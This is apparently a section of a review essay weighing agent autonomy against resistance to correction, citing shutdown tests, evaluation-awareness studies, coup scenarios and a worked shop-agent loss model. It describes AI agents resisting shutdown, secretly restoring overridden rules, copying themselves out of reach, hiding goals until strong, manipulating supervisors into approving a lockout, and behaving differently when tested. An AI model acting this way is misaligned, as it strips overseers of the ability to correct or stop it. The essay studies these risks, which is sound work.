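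Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models especially carefully on shutdown because it worries safety researchers. If so, the lower figure may reflect models' familiarity with the subject more than how agents generally respond to being stopped. The 15.8 per cent also counts several kinds of risky action taken under the threat of shutdown, many of which might do nothing to prevent it. It is therefore not the rate at which agents refuse to be switched off, and it can't be compared directly with rates from other laboratory tests. Still, agents took risky actions in nearly one scenario in six, which is too many to ignore, especially since nobody in the scenarios had asked for harm.

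Neither kind of test establishes how a model would behave in real use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it otherwise would, or it might treat an obviously staged emergency as a story and act as its villain.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this with one model, GPT-4.1, by telling it either that its setting was real or that it was a simulation. It took the risky action in 21.25 per cent of the "real" scenarios and 18.75 per cent of the "simulated" ones. They consider this a meaningful effect, but if the comparison used the 400 scenarios they sampled for a related experiment, the difference is ten scenarios and could be due to chance. A model told that a situation is real also may not treat it as real.

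The most disputed question in the review by Uuk and colleagues was whether models can work out for themselves that they are being tested. Of six studies on what models know about themselves and their situation, three found evidence for such awareness and three, including the one with the soundest method, found evidence against it. The overall rating was "weakly implausible", but it was the only rating whose direction depended on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies. The models were more than a year old by the time the review appeared, and newer ones may be better at spotting a test. More realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour responsibly.

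## Whether the danger lies in autonomy or in resistance to correction

In most recorded incidents, an automated system did harm because nobody stopped it in time. Laboratory tests have also raised the worry that a system might keep people from stopping it. Researchers disagree about which danger matters more. Some would limit how much an agent does by itself, while others care most about ensuring that it never resists correction. Others think the agent's task, its permissions and the people who give it orders matter more than its autonomy or its resistance to correction.

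### Giving up control step by step

As their title suggests, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to stop short of one kind of agent. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents later broke into. Their argument has four premises:

- Whenever users hand more of a task to a system, they give up some control over it.
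- With less control, they have fewer chances to catch an error before it causes others.
- An agent that can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set could override human control.
- Full autonomy of this kind has no clear benefit that would justify the risk.

They conclude that developers should build semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest of five levels, the program only prints the model's text. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks a tool and what to send it, and at the fourth, it decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting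 outsiders. An agent at the fifth level could open a security hole that no developer foresaw.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" supports its claim that risk rises with autonomy by judging how fourteen values, drawn from research on agents and marketing for them, fare at each level of autonomy. Privacy, safety and security get worse as autonomy increases. Efficiency could go either way, because an accurate agent saves more time when it does more, while an inaccurate one makes more errors for people to find and fix. These are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

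"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a nuclear false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by checking one warning system against another. The example is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and an irreversible act, but it has less bearing on whether a machine can safely do reversible work alone.

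For some tasks, however, involving a person would make the system more dangerous. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless car must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and has no time to consult anyone, though they accept that its autonomy reduces human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that such a car isn't fully autonomous in their sense, because it doesn't write its own code and drives within limits its makers set. This answers the objection but narrows their position, because their definition also excludes a shop agent that orders 400 pots of unwanted yoghurt every night while its owner sleeps.

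The definition is also ambiguous. The paper's example of the highest level is a program that creates code from a user's request and runs it. That describes an ordinary coding agent, even one that has no operational autonomy because its programmer approves every command. If the important words are "beyond predefined constraints", a coding agent that stays inside a sandbox is below the highest level. The paper then opposes agents that can escape the limits people put on them, which is closer to resisting correction than to working unattended.

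### An AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) favor building AI that is not an agent. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning actions it can take in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most ways in which people could lose control of an AI system.

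Operational autonomy is not on their list. An agent with all three properties could be dangerous even if it asked for approval at every step, because it might deceive the person approving. Their greatest fear is an agent that wants to preserve itself, looks for ways to avoid being turned off, and hides its goals while it is weaker than people. They recommend not building agents, in large part because agents might resist correction.

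Their alternative, Scientist AI, only answers questions. One part proposes theories to explain its data and gives more weight to simple theories that fit well. The other part combines the theories' predictions into a probability for each possible answer. It could estimate how likely the shop is to sell 400 pots of yoghurt, but the owner would have to place the order.

It could also check the orders that another agent proposes. Suppose a supplier's price for yoghurt falls from 60 pence a pot to 6. This could equally well be a clearance sale or a misprint, in which case the supplier will charge the full price. A system that assumes a clearance sale would assign no risk to the order. One that averages over both explanations would estimate a 50 per cent chance of a costly mistake, and would block the order if the owner had set a limit of 5 per cent.

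Bengio and his co-authors raise the main objection themselves, which is that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A harness turns a language model into an agent in nearly the same way. They suggest that a second copy of the system could refuse harmful questions, but they admit that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. They also observe that competition between companies and countries already favours more autonomous systems. People buy agents to save themselves work, so somebody will probably sell a product that automates this loop.

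### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Soares and colleagues expect programmers to get a complicated goal wrong on the first try. That mistake is survivable if people can stop the system and change it. A system that resists correction keeps acting on the faulty goal, even after learning that its programmers meant something else, because it judges the new goal by the one it already has. Soares and colleagues therefore think that failing to make an agent corrigible is reason enough to give up on a project.

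In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell answers colleagues who say that people can always switch a machine off. He argues that a machine more intelligent than people would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, a champion Go program, just by "putting stones on the right squares". In both cases, people know what they need to do but cannot do it against a stronger opponent.

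The comparison is limited because AlphaGo's moves on the board cannot stop anyone from unplugging it. Russell's conclusion requires a machine that is both clever and able to act outside its task. Agents are coming closer to that description. In the Singapore report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

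A stronger objection is that a system can cause great losses without ever resisting correction. Almost none of the systems in the incident records resisted it. Being able to correct an agent helps only after somebody notices the error, and it does not restore a deleted database.

Soares and colleagues could answer that a correctable error happens once. Suppose a bug costs a shop 500 pounds a night, starting on Monday. If the owner can change the agent, she fixes the bug on Tuesday morning and the loss stays at 500. If the agent lets her switch it off but secretly restores its old rule whenever she changes it, the shop has lost 1,500 pounds by Thursday morning. This answer works for losses the shop can survive. If the first error is a catastrophe, correcting the agent afterwards does not help, and somebody has to stop the agent before the error happens.

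### Harm by obedient systems

Both arguments can miss a system that does harm without resisting anyone, while people approve every step. How much harm a system can do depends on its task and its access, and an obedient system gives that power to whoever commands it. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is restricted when the agent has few tools. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy but low agency. It could do little damage even if nobody could stop it. The Singapore report likewise lists interruptibility separately from least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

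Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion. The commentary takes its name from the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of its crew for the sake of its mission. Its real examples of systems that caused harm without resisting anyone include trading programs that set off a sudden market crash while pursuing speed and profit, and YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching.

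Other examples in the commentary fit its argument badly. In his most famous line, HAL refuses an astronaut's order. The commentary also mentions simulated drones that may disable a communication link that obstructs their mission, which could cut off the people trying to recall them. These machines obey an earlier instruction by resisting a later one. The commentary's warning that agents decide too fast for people to oversee them is an argument about autonomy.

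Coups are a clearer example. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs human supporters, some of whom may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that military and government leaders could replace those people with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to them. The leader could approve every step such a system takes, correct it and switch it off at any time. The system would be more useful for the coup because it accepts correction.

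Forethought also describes "secretly loyal" systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. They obey whoever made them loyal and deceive everyone else. Whether they count as obedient or resistant depends on who is entitled to correct them.

One response is to let an AI system refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which summarises how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists first that they should not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". The full constitution still lets a model decline to join projects it finds morally abhorrent.

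Others think obedience is safer. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, a participant reports that many acquaintances prefer models that just follow orders. They worry that a model with long-term goals could decide to subvert human control for the greater good, and think a model that follows only its current instructions has less reason to. The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* also defends obedient AI, as long as responsible people give the orders and society strengthens defenders against attackers.

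That condition fails in a coup, where the person giving the orders is the danger. Even there, a corrigible model could refuse to help the leader, but if he could retrain it, he might train the refusal away. An agent that accepts every correction from its overseer therefore cannot protect anyone from that overseer, so laws or other people have to limit who may change it.

### Four nights in the shop

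A simple formula makes it easier to compare the three positions. Suppose an agent has started to do damage at a steady rate. Then

loss = loss per hour × (time to notice + time to stop).

The figures in this example are invented. A fault makes the shop agent lose 300 pounds an hour, or 5 pounds a minute. The owner notices after two minutes if she is watching and after eight hours if she is asleep. An agent that complies stops within a minute of her command, but one that resists keeps ordering for four hours, until she reaches somebody at the bank who can freeze the account.

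| | Agent complies | Agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Owner watching | 2 minutes + 1 minute: 15 pounds | 2 minutes + 4 hours: 1,210 pounds |
| Owner asleep | 8 hours + 1 minute: 2,405 pounds | 8 hours + 4 hours: 3,600 pounds |

The owner takes longer to notice a problem when the agent works unwatched, and longer to stop the agent when it resists. In this example, leaving the agent unwatched adds 2,390 pounds to the loss and resistance adds 1,195. These amounts depend on how long the owner sleeps and how quickly the bank responds, so they don't show that autonomy is twice as dangerous in general. If freezing the account took more than 7 hours and 59 minutes, a resisting agent that she watched would cost her more than a compliant one she left alone.

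The agent has operational autonomy in all four cases, since it places the orders itself even when she is watching. Autonomy lengthens the time to notice only by letting her go to bed. If an alarm woke her ten minutes after the fault began, a compliant agent would lose 55 pounds instead of 2,405 while still doing all the work. This weakens the case for reducing autonomy as such, at least where somebody can monitor the agent and the harm builds up slowly.

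Permissions mostly affect the loss per hour. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, for example, might lose nothing however long it runs. If the shop's bank refuses to pay out more than 200 pounds a night, the loss is at most 200 pounds in three of the four cases and 15 pounds in the fourth. But the agent must not be able to raise the limit, and if it finds a way round it, the loss is 300 pounds an hour again.

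The formula starts from a night when something has already gone wrong, so it ignores how often an agent resists. Perez found hardly any resistance among reported incidents, although successful resistance may go unreported. Suppose an agent resists on one faulty night in a hundred. The average loss is

owner asleep: 0.99 × 2,405 + 0.01 × 3,600 = 2,417 pounds

owner watching: 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 1,210 = 27 pounds.

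Watching the agent saves about 2,390 pounds a night, while removing all its resistance to correction as the owner sleeps would save 12. If resistance is rare and someone can stop the agent from outside, the owner gains far more from noticing faults sooner than from removing resistance.

Stopping also has a cost, which the formula omits. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. A nervous shop owner might stop her agent ten times by mistake for every real fault she catches. If each mistaken stop cost her 50 pounds in missed orders, she would lose 500 pounds, still much less than 2,405.

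### When nobody can stop the agent from outside

The four hours in the table depend on the bank. If nobody outside can stop the agent, the time to stop has no upper limit. Suppose it controls an account with 20,000 pounds and spends 300 pounds an hour. The money runs out after 66 hours and 40 minutes whether the owner notices after two minutes or eight hours, so watching a resisting agent saves her nothing. With a compliant agent, she loses the same amounts as before.

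Resistance on one faulty night in a hundred now costs a great deal. With the owner watching, the average loss is

0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 215 pounds,

and resistance accounts for 200 of it. Soares and colleagues and Russell have this situation in mind, with a system clever enough to have closed off every outside means of stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues were writing largely about products already on sale. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which systems people should prepare for.

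An outside stop may also halt only part of an agent's activity. Perez points out that many parties share control of an agent, including whoever runs the model, the tools and the computers, so stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. If the shop agent were buying through two accounts at 150 pounds an hour each, freezing one would still leave it losing 150 pounds an hour.

### When the harm takes seconds

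Some harm is done before anyone could notice it, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Suppose a single mistaken order costs the shop 2,400 pounds as soon as the agent sends it. The loss is then the same in all four cases. Even a watchful owner needs two minutes to notice, so it makes no difference whether the agent would have obeyed her.

If the supplier held each order for ten minutes, the stop would be useful again in one case. An owner watching a compliant agent could cancel within three minutes and lose nothing. In the other three cases, the shop would still lose 2,400 pounds, because the owner would be asleep or the agent would keep the order in place until the ten minutes had passed.

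Requiring her approval for each order might also help, and the argument for reducing autonomy is most convincing here. But approval works only if she reads the requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the owner did no better, the average loss would fall only from 2,400 pounds to 2,074, and the agent could no longer work while she slept. A spending limit would probably protect her better. In Chai and Railton's example of a car about to hit something, there is no time for a delay or an approval, so the passengers' safety depends on how well the car drives.

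### Whether resistance needs autonomy

Soares and colleagues write that corrigibility problems arise only when an agent has "enough autonomy and general intelligence" to consider ways of avoiding a stop, such as disabling the shutdown code. Autonomy here seems to mean the ability to think of such a plan and act on it, which is more than working unattended.

An agent without operational autonomy could still manipulate its supervisors or try to get sabotage past them. If the shop owner had to approve every action, the agent might ask to "update the login settings" when the update would lock her out, and a tired owner might agree. Bengio and his co-authors warn that even a system shut inside a closed computing environment can affect the world through the people who operate it. Resistance can therefore matter without operational autonomy, but only if a person who could refuse goes along with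 it.

Working unattended removes this obstacle and gives the agent time. In the table, a resisting agent could defy its owner from the first minute. Suppose instead that it needs half an hour to copy itself to a machine she can't reach. If she is watching, she stops it after three minutes and loses 15 pounds instead of 1,210. If she is asleep, it finishes copying itself long before she wakes, and she still loses 3,600 pounds. Watching now saves her 3,585 pounds if the agent would resist and only 2,390 if it would comply, so going to bed is riskier with a resisting agent. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* makes the related point that people may find it difficult to shut down a highly advanced autonomous system without its cooperation, and that this cooperation matters more as they give such systems more responsibility.

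Watching the agent only when something seems wrong may not be enough. The agent could make the copy on a quiet night weeks before the fault, and the owner would then lose 1,210 pounds even if she noticed the first bad order within two minutes. Bengio and his co-authors expect a self-preserving system to behave well until it is strong enough to stop hiding its goals. The owner can protect herself against this by making copying impossible from the start, for example by giving the agent no access to other machines.

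An agent can be autonomous without resisting correction, since it can work alone for years and still stop whenever its owner asks. But if it learns to resist her successfully, it keeps working alone whether or not she permits it.
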